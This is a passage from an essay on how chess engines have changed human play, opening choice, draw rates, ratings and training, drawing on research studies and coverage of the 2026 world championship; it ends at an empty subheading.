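Players use that freedom on White's sixth move in the Najdorf. *How have White's Responses to the Najdorf Changed over the Years?* tracks games between players rated above 2400. In recent years, all the bigger lines have lost popularity, while lesser-known moves have gained. One of these, 6.Rg1, moves a rook one square and started to catch on around 2020. Another, 6.Bd3, is more popular than ever. 6.f4 had dropped out of use in the data Lappo and colleagues studied, which runs to 2019, but it has since regained some popularity.

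### Ten versions of AlphaZero

If strong play forced everyone into one style, players would have less freedom to choose between styles as they improved. In 2023 Zahavy and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained a team of ten AlphaZero players to see whether strong players could differ. All ten shared one neural network, with a label in the input to identify the player. One player was rewarded only for winning. The other nine were also rewarded for placing their pieces, on average, differently from their most similar teammate. This extra reward fell to zero once two players were a set distance apart and became negative beyond it, to keep them from playing badly just to be different.

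The players developed recognizable habits. Some castled early, while another castled late and sometimes on the less usual side. One tended to develop its bishop behind an advanced knight's pawn. In popular openings they chose different moves, all of which grandmasters also play, including 6.Bd3 against the Najdorf, which was unusual at the time.

The team was also strong, and most of its members beat an ordinary AlphaZero given the same amount of training. The best member was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, and choosing the most successful player for each opening raised the lead to 50. The strongest player overall was not the best in any particular opening. The 50-point lead would not carry over directly to ordinary chess. The matches began from 74 positions that a grandmaster had picked to favour one side, to avoid too many draws, and the researchers chose the player for each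 position using results from many other games that started there.

Even this team agreed more often than not. Across 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves when each looked ahead with 400 simulated continuations, the amount used in training. With 100,000 simulations, the average fell to 1.65. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that better play may leave less room for variety, or that the training may have produced differences that show up mainly at 400 simulations. If the first explanation is right, a grandmaster who runs an engine overnight should expect it to recommend fewer moves.

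The experiment shows that strong play doesn't require a single style, but DeepMind got this variety by rewarding it directly. Players who study with an ordinary engine need another reason to differ from each other, and the most obvious one is their opponents.

### Preparation as a game

Opponents have been able to look up a player's habits quickly since the first chess databases. Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, quotes Kasparov on his 1987 match in Germany. It took about ten minutes to find 192 of his opponents' games, and "because I knew their habits, I could lead them into traps." In the 1990s the website The Week in Chess began publishing tournament games from around the world every week. Engines then made those records more dangerous to the player, because an opponent who expects a certain move can use an engine to look for the best reply.

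A simple example with invented numbers shows how this affects the choice of opening. White can play opening A or opening B, and Black has time to prepare for only one. The table gives White's expected score.

| | Black prepared for A | Black prepared for B |
|---|---|---|
| White plays A | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| White plays B | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Opening A scores better than B whether Black is surprised (0.60 vs. 0.56) or prepared (0.50 vs. 0.48). But if White always plays A, opponents will prepare for it and hold White to 0.50. White would then do better with B, which scores 0.56 against an opponent who has prepared for A. Always playing B would be even worse than always playing A, since it scores only 0.48 once opponents prepare for it.

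White's solution is to mix. Let p be the probability of playing A. White averages 0.50p + 0.56(1 − p) if Black prepares for A, and 0.60p + 0.48(1 − p) if Black prepares for B. The first figure falls as p rises and the second grows, so White's guaranteed score is highest where they are equal:

0.08(1 − p) = 0.10p, so p = 4/9

White plays A about 44% of the time and B about 56%, and averages 0.533 whatever Black does. Between equal players, that is worth about 23 rating points. Black prepares for A two-thirds of the time, so White gains nothing by changing the mix. This is the equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its plan alone.

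White plays B, the weaker opening, more often because Black's preparation lowers White's score by 0.08 points in B and 0.10 in A. If better engines let a prepared Black hold White to 0.46 in A, the loss there would rise to 0.14 and White would play A only 36% of the time. Stronger engines can therefore make players choose the main line less often even though it is still the best opening.

B is worth playing only if it scores better against an unprepared opponent than A does against a prepared one. If an engine found a reply to B so simple that White scored only 0.49 even against unprepared players, White would go back to playing A every time.

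The model assumes that both sides know these four scores and that Black can't predict White's choice in any one game. It also leaves out the effect of practice. A player who divides their study between two openings may play both a little worse, which favours sticking to one.

How much each player needs to vary also depends on what opponents know. Opponents can look up a professional's past games, so each professional has to vary. If opponents know only what the field as a whole plays, 44% of players could specialize in A and 56% in B with the same result. The population would be just as varied, but each player would play only one opening.

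If nobody prepares against White, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.56, so White should play A in every game. If everyone else faces the same scores, they should also play A, and no variety remains. An amateur who plays strangers online is close to this situation, as is anyone who takes AI advice on a task with no opponent.

Lappo and colleagues found that masters tend to avoid the most common replies to 1.d4. That fits this reasoning, although their model can't show why masters avoid those replies.

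### Surprise at the top level

Carlsen has described elite preparation as a search for ideas that engines miss, either completely or at low depth, so that he can take opponents into lines he knows better than they do. Some players even choose moves that engines rate below the alternatives. At the 2024 Candidates, the 18-year-old Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered the Ruy Lopez with a move that engines had long rated below the standard replies. TechSpot reports that Lékó, who was commentating, had not seen it for 25 years. The opponent had to think for himself, and Praggnanandhaa won. In another game there, Hikaru Nakamura chose a little-studied branch of a mainstream opening but only drew. Two games can't show how well the approach works, and reporters are more likely to remember the surprises that succeed.

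The 2026 world championship match in Geneva, between the champion Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov, shows more fully how players vary their openings. Gukesh defended the first game with the Berlin, then opened the second with the quiet London System. IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026) raised the question of whether he would risk the Berlin again now that Sindarov's trainers had had time to look for an answer. He played it again in game three, but in a different line, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 3* (2026). Sindarov used the Petroff in games four and ten. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 6* (2026) reports that he won game six in 25 moves with the Hyperaccelerated Dragon, a less common form of the Sicilian, after giving up a rook for a minor piece on move 13.

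In game ten, each player tried to escape the other's preparation. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) describes Gukesh's eighth move, 8.Qe2, as new in master play and a way around a large body of Petroff theory. Sindarov replied with 9...Rb8, which Gukesh evidently had not expected, since he spent more than twenty minutes on his answer. Statistics that classify openings by their first two moves would show nothing new here, because game four was also a Petroff. Such statistics can stay the same even when players produce more novelties and have to think for themselves sooner.

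### Faster games and shuffled pieces

Carlsen has also looked for formats in which preparation counts for less. After defending his title in 2021, he declined to defend it again, citing a lack of motivation. He turned more towards rapid and blitz, where shorter time limits lead to more mistakes, but kept playing slow chess and won Norway Chess in 2025. In November 2026 he played in the pilot of the Total Chess World Championship Tour in Budapest, where the group games were "fast classical", with 45 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move.

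Carlsen also promotes freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before the game. There are 960 possible starting positions, so memorized opening preparation is almost useless. An analysis cited in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess and its implications* (Qi, 2026) puts White's average advantage across these positions at 0.33 pawns, compared with an engine evaluation of about 0.22 to 0.25 for the normal start. Freestyle's rules make positions more varied regardless of the players' tastes. Players also lose most of their reason to be unpredictable, because opponents can't prepare for a position that the organizers haven't chosen yet.

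### Draws

Much of the dissatisfaction with classical chess is about draws. Qi puts the draw rate at up to 65–75% in elite classical games and 95% for top engines. Praggnanandhaa, a leading player, drew 68 of his 108 classical games (63%) from August 2025 to September 2026, according to Plysight's *Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu's chess, by the numbers* (2026). He tied for first place in the 2026 Sinquefield Cup by drawing all nine games, according to World Chess' *pragg breaks the draw curse to take control at gct finals*.

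It is harder to tell whether elite draws have become more common. *Is Classical Chess Dead From Draws?* found that the average draw rate rose from 2008 to 2018 in classical games between players rated above 2750. Figures from ChessBase (2017) imply that 53% of games between players above 2600 were drawn from 1971 to mid-2017. But these figures include rapid and blitz games and somewhat weaker players, so comparing them with today's 65–75% doesn't show whether draws have increased.

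Below the elite, Ben-Moshe and Genesove could compare games between the same two players, with the same colours, before and after the pandemic. The draw rate in these games rose from 30% to 34%, so the increase does not come from a change in who was playing. It may come from players improving rather than from shared preparation, because stronger players draw more. Before the pandemic, evenly matched opponents drew about 27% of their games at a rating of 1700 and 40% at 2300.

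The share of draws in world championship matches varies widely. All twelve classical games were drawn in 2018, seven of eleven in 2021, and nine of fourteen in 2024. In the 2026 match, eight of the first ten games were draws and Sindarov led by two points, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026). Some of those draws involved risky play. Gukesh, two points behind, chose the double-edged Modern Defence in game nine to create winning chances, and ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) called the resulting draw the most error-ridden game of the match to that point.

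Players' willingness to take risks depends partly on what a draw is worth. Qi found noticeably fewer draws than usual among players above 2700 in March 2026, and attributes this partly to the Candidates, where a win is worth much more than a draw. Sindarov won five of his first six games there, even though everyone had access to the same engines. *A Visual Recap of Norway Chess 2026* explains how that tournament changes the incentive through its scoring. A classical win earns three points, while a draw earns each player one point and is followed by a fast deciding game for another half point. Two equal players who draw twice can expect 2.5 points each, but if they win one game each, they get three. Under ordinary scoring, each would finish with one point either way.

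## Has play without an engine become better or worse?

Researchers who have graded tournament games with engines agree that the world's best players choose better moves today than in the 1980s. But the gain since 1985 is small, most of it came before the early 2010s, and nobody has shown how much of it engines caused. Ratings can't settle the question because they can stay flat while everyone improves. The claim that some abilities have declined rests mostly on opinion.

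### Three ways to grade a move

Engine agreement is how often a player's move matches the engine's first choice. It ignores how bad the player's other moves were, so a player who misses the best move by one centipawn (a hundredth of a pawn) gets the same mark as one who gives away the queen. It also depends on the type of position. When one player captures a piece, there is often only one sensible way to recapture, and nearly everyone finds it. A player who often exchanges pieces will therefore tend to agree with the engine more.

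Centipawn loss records the size of an error but not its consequences. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests computer-written chess commentary, gives the formula that Lichess uses to turn an evaluation of c centipawns into a percentage chance of winning:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2/(1 + e^(−0.00368c)) − 1)

A mistake that takes a player from 0.00 to −1.00 lowers their estimated winning chances from 50% to 41%, while one that takes them from +7.00 to +6.00 lowers those chances from 93% to 90%. Both mistakes lose 100 centipawns, but the first lowers the player's chances by about three times as many percentage points.

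Accuracy corrects for this by scoring a game on how far each move lowers the chance of winning. But that chance is estimated from the results of particular players. Lichess uses rapid games by players rated 2300 on its site, according to chessenginelab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy*. Grandmasters with hours to think turn a small advantage into a win more often than those players do, so the formula understates how much a small error lowers a grandmaster's chance of winning.

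All three measures also depend on how difficult the positions are. A player who aims for quiet draws can score better on them than one who aims for complicated wins, without being stronger. They also count a deliberate second-best move as an error, even when it is a sensible way to take the opponent out of their preparation. The engine's best move is the best one against perfect play, which no human opponent provides. *Hallucinations on the Board* reports that human annotators routinely disagree with the engine about moves that lower winning chances by 10 to 20 percentage points, often for sound practical reasons. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) finds that positions engines assess as equal do not give people equal results.

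### Why agreement does not prove imitation

Players who match the engine more often may be copying it, or they may be getting better. When a position has one best move, anyone who improves will find it more often, whether they learned from an engine, a coach or a book.

Suppose half of all positions have one good move and the other half have four equally good ones. A player finds the only good move 60% of the time and chooses among the four at random, which matches the engine's first choice 25% of the time. Overall agreement with the engine is 42.5%. A human coach then helps this player find the only good move 70% of the time, and agreement rises to 47.5%. A second player starts at the same level and doesn't improve, but learns from the engine to play its first choice among four equal moves 35% of the time. This player's agreement also rises to 47.5%.

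Researchers could tell these two players apart by looking only at positions where several moves are equally good. Skill gives no reason to prefer the move an engine lists first, so if players began choosing that move more often, it would point to imitation. The change over time is better evidence than the rate of agreement at any one time, because human habits may match the engine's order by chance.

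Another test would look at moves that only a particular engine favoured, since players who had simply improved would have no reason to share that engine's mistakes. Dvoretsky complained in 2010, for example, that engines underrated positional sacrifices. If players were copying those engines, they should have avoided such sacrifices at the time and taken them up after AlphaZero. The test would require comparing each game with the engines of its own day as well as with a modern one, but the long studies of elite play have graded every game with a single modern engine.

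*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) also compared human and engine style, but without matching moves. It measured how much tension remains on the board and found that engines keep it higher than people do. Human play has evidently not become a copy of engine play, although only measurements spanning several decades would show whether it is getting closer.

### The best players from 1985 to 2021

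In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) followed elite players through most of the engine era. For each year they took the 20 highest-rated players in the world, the 20 highest-rated under age 20 and the 20 highest-rated over 65. They collected these players' slow tournament games and dropped the first ten moves, which are mostly known theory at this level, and everything after move 60. That left 11.6 million moves, half by the selected players and half by their opponents. They graded these moves with Stockfish 16, searching 15 half-moves deep.

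They then compared each group's yearly average with the rating of the best engine available to players that year. They left out Deep Blue and AlphaZero because nobody could train with them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two series rose together in a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Correlation with engine strength | Top 20 | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
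| Engine agreement | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.18† |
| Centipawn loss | −0.71 | −0.49 | −0.62 |
| Winning chances lost per move | −0.47 | −0.65 | −0.57 |
| Errors of 50 to 100 centipawns | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| Errors of 200 centipawns or more | −0.29† | −0.14† | −0.45 |

† Too weak to distinguish from zero.

All of these correlations point towards better play as engines got stronger, but they are poor evidence that engines caused the improvement. Any two series that rise over the same 37 years will correlate, so the world's population would correlate with engine strength too. Comparing changes from one year to the next would be a stricter test, but Bilalić and colleagues compared the yearly levels.

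The seniors provide a rough check. People over 65 in the 1990s presumably trained with engines less than the world's elite did, yet their accuracy also rose with engine strength, and the gap between 0.52 and 0.75 is not statistically significant. The top 20 differed clearly from the seniors only in engine agreement. Imitation would produce this pattern, since the top players would copy the engine's first choice while both groups got better. Memorized preparation would also produce it. The data on seniors are thin because many of the best older players rarely competed.

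Whether the best players benefited most also depends on the measure. The correlation is strongest in the top 20 if we measure accuracy, but weakest there if we measure winning chances lost.

#### When did they improve?

The top 20 played at a steady level until the mid-to-late 1990s, improved until the early 2010s and then levelled off. The best engine on sale passed the best human players between 2002 and 2006, so the improvement began while engines were still weaker than the best humans. The much stronger neural-network engines arrived during the plateau and brought no visible gain. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that older engines were already so far ahead that a better one added little. Scores may also be too close to the maximum to show much further improvement, since some elite players now average 97% accuracy over a year.

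To look for sudden changes, the researchers fitted eleven models, some with breaks in the trend and some without, and checked which best predicted held-back data. For juniors, they found a jump in both accuracy and agreement around 1999, with nearly all estimates falling between 1998 and 2000. For the top 20, they found no clear break in accuracy. The model showed a break in agreement around 1986, but that date is at the very edge of the data and too early for engines to have helped grandmasters.

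The juniors' jump is the study's best sign of a computer effect, because these players were still learning when strong engines reached home computers. But the internet and large game databases arrived at the same time. The selected model also assumes a constant level before the break, although the juniors had been improving since 1985, so some of the jump may be gradual progress. With only 20 juniors a year, many of whom stay in the group for several years, a few exceptional teenagers can also raise the average.

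The researchers checked the models by fitting them to games with the white pieces and using them to predict the same players' games with the black pieces. The timing of the jump also fit the games with black, so it is unlikely to be a statistical accident. But this check can't separate the effect of engines from anything else that changed for teenagers in 1999. Bilalić and colleagues call their evidence for an effect of 1990s computers "largely circumstantial".

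An earlier version of the work, *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, used 2.8 million moves and reported substantial gains at two points, in the late 1990s and again when neural-network engines appeared. The later version used four times as many moves and did not find the second gain.

In 2020 and 2021, the last two years of the data, both the top 20 and the juniors played worse. Neural-network engines had just become widely available, so deskilling is one possible explanation. But the pandemic had also closed most tournaments and moved others into players' homes, and faster time limits were spreading. The researchers mention the pandemic and faster time limits as possible causes, and their models did not identify the dip as a lasting change. Two unusual years are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

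Accuracy can also miss a change in how someone plays. In 2019 Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said his style had become very different. He began to give up material for long-term activity, and from July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss. Yet by the study's measures, he had played slightly better in 2012 and 2013.

#### Better moves or better memory?

From the mid-1990s to 2010, the share of the top 20 players' moves that matched an engine's rose by only about two percentage points. Bilalić and colleagues tried to exclude memorized moves by starting their analysis at move 11, but TechSpot reports that masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory. The opening phase has also grown longer over the past 150 years, according to *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches*.

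Players could have made the two-point gain by memorizing slightly more moves, without getting any better at thinking for themselves. In a 40-move game, the 30 moves from move 11 onwards count. If a player matches the engine on 90% of memorized moves and 55% of the others, each extra move played from memory raises the game's agreement with the engine by about 1.2 percentage points (35 divided by 30). Two extra memorized moves per game would therefore more than account for the rise.

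The best evidence that memory is not the whole explanation comes from *The Elo ratings* (Voigt, 2021), which used Stockfish to grade more than 300,000 games and separated the results by move number. Among players rated around 2600, average centipawn loss fell over the years, both in the opening and later in the game. Good preparation can still help at move 30, because it leads to positions the player has studied and leaves more time on the clock, but players have to find most of those later moves themselves.

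### World champions over a longer period

*Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) covers more than 24,000 games between world champions and their opponents over 125 years. Performance rose throughout the twentieth century, most sharply in the 1990s. From the mid-1990s to 2010, agreement with the engine rose by more than eight percentage points, four times the increase that Bilalić and colleagues found in the top 20.

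The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of players. There have been few world champions, so one very precise champion can raise the average even if elite chess as a whole hasn't changed. The top 20 is the better guide to what happened to strong players in general.

Strittmatter and colleagues followed the same players as they aged, which yearly averages can't do. Performance rises in youth, peaks and then declines, and over the century this whole curve shifted towards younger ages. The shift followed year of birth, which makes it a cohort effect. We would expect this pattern if engines mainly helped people who grew up with them. If engines had helped everybody as soon as they appeared, players of 20, 40 and 60 would all have improved in the same years, which is called a period effect.

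This fits the juniors' jump around 1999. However, nobody can separate the effects of age, birth year and calendar year without an extra assumption, because any two of them determine the third. Later generations also differ in more than their access to engines. For example, modern professionals play many more games than their predecessors did a century ago (Medical Xpress, 2020). Strittmatter and colleagues attribute the shift to greater experience, which digital training may have made easier to get.

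More recent figures cover only title matches. Mehmet Ismail uses Stockfish to estimate the "missed points" in each game. As Chessdom explains, a player who blunders from a winning position into a losing one misses a full point, and a player who loses a drawn position misses half a point. ChessBase's *Discussion about the level of play at the World Championship match* reports that players missed more than one point per game on average until the 1921 match, and far fewer in the years up to 2024. Ismail credits engines with only part of this improvement, because it began long before they existed.

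*Exact, Exacting*, a Lichess analysis of the same matches, finds that centipawn loss dropped further from about 2007 and varied less from game to game. That is consistent with an engine effect. But title matches are a poor test of unaided skill, because each player has months and a team of helpers to prepare for a single opponent.

*Beyond Pieces* also finds that players in 1,204 historical games made fewer errors over time. It treats a correlation of −0.85 between accuracy and centipawn loss as a sign that players have become more skilled. Both scores come from the same engine evaluations, so they would correlate even if players had become worse.

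### Ratings can't measure a shared improvement

After each game, a player's rating changes by

K × (actual score − expected score)

where K is a fixed number, 20 for many adults, and the expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Take a player rated 2000 who regularly meets one rated 1800. The stronger player should score 76%. If both get better by the same amount, the stronger player will still score 76%, and on average neither rating will change. The same is true for the whole world. If every player improved by 100 points overnight, the next rating list would look like the last one. A player who stood still while the others improved would lose points without playing any worse.

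Stronger players draw more, so draw rates can show some changes in skill that ratings miss. Ben-Moshe and Genesove used this to interpret the rise in draws after the pandemic. They found the ratings at which players before the pandemic had drawn, won and lost at the new rates. Players rated 2000 after the pandemic had results like those of players rated 2144 before it, and those rated 1700 matched players previously rated 1906. Yet the median rating had barely changed, from 1951 to 1928, and players who had started in the same rating bracket ended up, on average, within about seven points of the rating expected from earlier patterns.

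That is what a large shared improvement would look like, and Ben-Moshe and Genesove think better engines are a possible cause. But a gain of 144 to 206 points within a few years would be enormous, and players can also draw more because they have become more cautious. Ben-Moshe and Genesove acknowledge that attitudes to risk or habits from online play may have changed during the pandemic. It is also puzzling that they find the largest gains among weaker players, while Riedl and Bogert found that stronger players on Lichess gained more from engine feedback. Someone would have to grade the moves from these tournament games to show whether people played better or only drew more.

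#### Inflation and deflation

Ratings have inflated if players with a given rating play worse than players with that rating used to, and deflated if they play better. The number of players above 2600 or 2700 has grown since the 1990s, which many take as a sign of inflation. To test this, researchers compare the moves of people who had the same rating in different years.

Regan, Macieja and Haworth found in *Understanding distributions of chess performances* that ratings had stayed stable since the 1970s. About a decade later, Voigt found that ratings had deflated. Players with a given rating made moves of about the same quality from 1993 to 2004, but after that their centipawn loss fell. By 2019, a player was stronger than one with the same rating in 2000.

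Voigt blames the rating rules. FIDE kept lowering the minimum rating, from 2205 before 1993 to 1600 in 2004 and eventually to 1000, so children began to enter the list early, with low ratings, and then improved. Suppose a child rated 1100 already plays like a 1300. An adult rated 1300 should score 76% against an 1100 but scores only 50% against this child, and loses about five points per game without playing any worse. The adult is now underrated too and will take points from other players.

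The statistician Jeff Sonas, who advises FIDE, reached a similar conclusion from results alone. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), he found that players with a 200-point advantage had scored only 68% over the previous five years instead of the expected 76%, so the ratings exaggerated the differences between players. Every January from 2010 to 2024, FIDE's rating list contained between 20,000 and 21,000 players at 2200 or above, even though the number of weaker players kept growing.

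In a longer supplement with the same title, Sonas (2023) counted 269 players rated 2600 or above in November 2020 and 234 in October 2023. Sonas thinks the number fell because rating deflation had finally reached the grandmasters, not because elite chess was getting weaker. Deflation affects grandmasters last because they mostly play each other. This explanation assumes that the elite should grow along with the rest of the chess world, but Voigt's results support the explanation, since they show better moves at the same rating.

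FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced a correction that took effect on 1 March 2024. Every player rated between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase, and the minimum rating became 1400. Under Sonas's formula, the increase was 40% of the difference between the player's rating and 2000, so a player rated 1000 gained 400 points and a player rated 1500 gained 200. New players' first ratings are now calculated as if they had also drawn two games against opponents rated 1800, so that fewer people start too low. In Sonas's simulations, the changes removed about two-thirds of the gap between expected and actual scores.

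The change raised a club player's rating from 1500 to 1700 that month without any improvement in play, so studies that compare ratings from before and after it have to adjust for it. In 2025, FIDE also stopped treating rating gaps of more than 400 points as 400 for players rated above 2650, so these players now gain fewer points for beating much weaker opponents (*FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'*, 2025).

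The correction may not have ended deflation. vladchess's *FIDE Ratings Revisited* finds that ratings are still falling at every percentile of the list, including the top 1%. But the rating at each percentile also falls when many beginners join, because the top 1% then includes more players and reaches further down the list.

### Younger grandmasters

The falling age of the youngest grandmaster looks like independent evidence that people now learn faster. Bobby Fischer set the record in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and it lasted until Judit Polgár beat it by two months in 1991. By 2002 it had dropped to 12 years and 7 months, and when Bilalić and colleagues wrote, it was 12 years and 4 months. They attribute the fall to strong engines, home computers and the internet together.

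The timing suggests that computers in general, more than superhuman engines, lowered the age record for becoming a grandmaster. The record fell by almost three years between 1991 and 2002, when the best players could still compete with any engine they could buy. It fell by only three months over the next two decades, as engines became far stronger than any human. But an engine doesn't have to be superhuman to teach a ten-year-old, and the record can't keep falling at the same rate, because children need a minimum amount of time to learn the game.

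Age records also tend to be broken when more people try to break them, even if the typical player develops no faster than before. Sonas counted about 44,000 players rated between 2000 and 2399 in January 2004 and about 66,000 in January 2019. FIDE doesn't seem to have made the title easier to get, since it awarded an average of 54.5 a year in 2002–2005, in 2008–2015 and in 2016–2019.

Ordinary players also seem to peak earlier than they used to. In 1978, Arpad Elo, who invented the rating system, put the peak at about age 36. Sonas found that in games from 2015 to 2021, players gained rating points on average until about age 29 and lost them afterwards. Rating deflation probably exaggerates this shift, because when underrated children take points from everyone else, adults' ratings start to fall before their play gets worse.

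Both players in the 2026 world championship match are about 20. In *The Grandmasters Who Never Read a Chess Book*, Fraser argues that their generation reached the top faster because it learned differently, but does not think it plays better than earlier champions did. Fraser gives no measurements, though, and Ismail's figures for title matches suggest that the standard of play has risen.

### Has long-range planning declined?

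Fraser also quotes an article in the Spanish newspaper El País, which says that deep strategy and long-term thinking are now secondary because computers have taught young players a different kind of chess. The article's evidence is an interview in which Sindarov said that he rarely reads chess books and doesn't look up past champions' games on his own. His answers describe how he studies, but nobody measured how well he plans.

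Sindarov's training doesn't fit the argument well either. His trainer, Roman Vidonyak, has him work at a board without a computer for eight hours a day, 10 to 14 days at a time, on 17 separate skills. If he does rely more on calculation than earlier champions did, his trainer's methods may be part of the reason.

The move data are weak evidence against a decline in planning. Overlooking a tactic often loses 200 centipawns or more at once, while a poor plan tends to lose a little on each of several moves. If planning had got worse, small errors should have become more common. Among the top 20 players they became rarer, and the rate of errors of 50 to 100 centipawns followed engine strength much more closely than the rate of large blunders did. But many small errors are tactical too, so the size of an error is only a rough guide to its cause.

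Researchers could run a better test by grading the same games with both a shallow and a deep engine search. A shallow search is enough to expose a tactical mistake, but the damage from a bad plan may appear only in a deep one. They could then check whether errors that only the deep search finds have become more common since the 1990s. None of the studies above separated errors this way.

INSEAD Knowledge reports the only weakness that researchers have measured: players who trained with chess computers were worse at recognizing and exploiting human mistakes, because computers make different mistakes from people.

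## How players learn from engines

How much players learn from an engine depends partly on how much of the thinking they still have to do. Training with an engine can mean playing against it, having it check a finished game, or getting its help while choosing a move, and each leaves the player with different work.

A player who uses an engine as a practice opponent has to find every move, anticipate the replies and deal with the consequences without help, as in a tournament. Books can't offer this practice, because a real opponent soon plays something the book doesn't cover. But the player can't tell from a loss alone which move caused it.

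With feedback after the task, the player decides alone, and the engine then marks the mistakes and shows better moves. The player still has to work out why those moves were better and recognize the idea when it comes up again. Lichess's post-game analysis works this way, though Riedl and Bogert could not cleanly separate its effect from the motivation of the players who request it.

*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, divides help that arrives while the player is still deciding into attention signals and action signals. In chess, an attention signal warns that the position is critical but leaves the player to find the move, while an action signal gives the move.

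### The machine as a practice opponent

The best evidence on practice opponents comes from a time when most chess computers were weaker than a good club player. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) asked whether these machines helped tournament players by substituting for human practice partners, who were often scarce. The first home chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977, and worldwide sales were about 1.4 million in 1981. Gaessler and Piezunka used Soviet players as a comparison group because they had practically no access to chess computers until 1989. The Soviet Union made no competitive model, and a Western embargo on electronics kept foreign ones out.

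If chess computers help, Western players should pull ahead of Soviet players after 1977, and Soviet players should catch up after 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka followed about 20,000 players through more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Their basic model was

rating = αᵢ + β × access + age effect + δₜ

Here αᵢ is a player's usual level, the age effect accounts for the normal rise and decline over a career, and δₜ covers anything that changed for everyone in year t. Access is 1 if the player's region had chess computers that year and 0 otherwise, so β is the gain from access. With invented numbers, if Western ratings rose by 30 points after 1977 and Soviet ratings by 19, β would be 11.

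The actual estimate was also 11 Elo points, give or take about 6. That raises a player's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. The timing fits too, since Gaessler and Piezunka found no systematic difference between the two regions' ratings before 1977. A gap opened while only the West had the machines, and it closed after 1989.

A gain of 11 points is small, but it is an average over everyone in a region with chess computers, including people who never used one. If a quarter of Western players trained with a chess computer and nobody else gained or lost points, the players who trained would have gained 44 points on average.

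The estimate may also be too low, because if Western players improved together, their ratings would rise only through games against outsiders. In games between Western and Soviet players, access raised the chance of winning by six percentage points, which is more than an 11-point rating gain would suggest.

The evidence from move quality is weaker. Gaessler and Piezunka graded 21 million moves with Stockfish and estimated that access to engines reduced the average loss by about 0.4 centipawns per move, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

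#### Was it really the machines?

Soviet players' lives changed in many ways around 1989, and some of those changes could have affected their chess, so Gaessler and Piezunka also compared players within the same region. Someone who easily beats a machine has little to learn from playing it, so access should mainly have helped players weaker than the best machine on sale. They found that it did, and that the benefit grew as the machines improved. These players' centipawn loss also fell clearly as the machines got stronger.

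As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the machines had been 250 or 500 points stronger than they were. The effect became much smaller and often disappeared, as it should if the real machines had caused it.

Two other patterns suggest that the machines replaced human practice partners. Players gained more from access in countries with few chess events per player. Players with access also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they had used some tournaments mainly for practice.

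The early chess computers always opened the same way when they had White. They were better opponents with Black, so owners mostly played White. If this practice improved their play, they should have gained more with White. Western players' moves did improve more with White than with Black, although the difference could be due to chance.

Because weaker players gained most, the machines also slowed the growth of the gap between strong and weak players. From 1980 to 1988, the standard deviation of ratings, a measure of their spread, grew by 7 points in Western Europe and by 15 in the Soviet Union. Riedl and Bogert found the opposite on Lichess, where access to the engine widened the gap. The results may differ because the best players in the 1980s could beat the machines and so had little to gain from them. Today's engines are stronger than any human, and strong players may understand more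 of their analysis than weaker players do.

### Opponents that rarely blunder

Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players who trained with machines were worse at exploiting human mistakes. People blunder when they are tired or distracted, and machines don't, so players who train with machines get less practice at noticing and punishing such errors. Gaessler and Piezunka counted a move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was among the largest 10%. They then measured how much an opponent's blunder raised a player's chance of winning in games between Western and Soviet players.

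The results in the table are percentage-point differences relative to a player who had no access to chess computers and whose opponent did not blunder.

| | Opponent did not blunder | Opponent blundered |
|---|---|---|
| No access to chess computers | 0 | +32.4 |
| Access to chess computers | +7.7 | +37.3 |

An opponent's blunder was worth 32.4 points to players without access and 29.6 points to players with it, a small but statistically significant difference. Players with access were better overall, and they still won more often when the opponent blundered, though by a slightly smaller margin.

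They may not even have missed more of the blunders. A player who already wins more often has less to gain from an opponent's mistake, and this alone could produce the same pattern. A more direct test would be to check whether the player's reply to each blunder punished it.

In INSEAD Knowledge, Gaessler and Piezunka recommend combining machine training with practice against people. They also suggest that a machine might train people better if it occasionally blundered as humans do.

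### Help while the player is deciding

Engines can now give any learner the best move at any moment, which the machines of the 1980s could not do reliably. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a 12-week trial to test what happens when students can ask for that move, described in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the trial involved 216 members of chess clubs who had trained for at least a year, about half of them 18 or younger. The researchers paid the players $10 plus bonuses of up to $150, and the players' coaches reminded them to practise.

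In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers describe how the students used their platform. Alongside their usual lessons, the students played against an engine set to their level. At critical moments, the platform alerted them that there was a best move to find, but didn't name it. After they moved, the platform either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed and why it mattered.

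Everyone played against an AI, received these alerts during the game and got this feedback after each critical move. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation, so players in that group could get the answer without searching for a move themselves.

#### What the percentages mean

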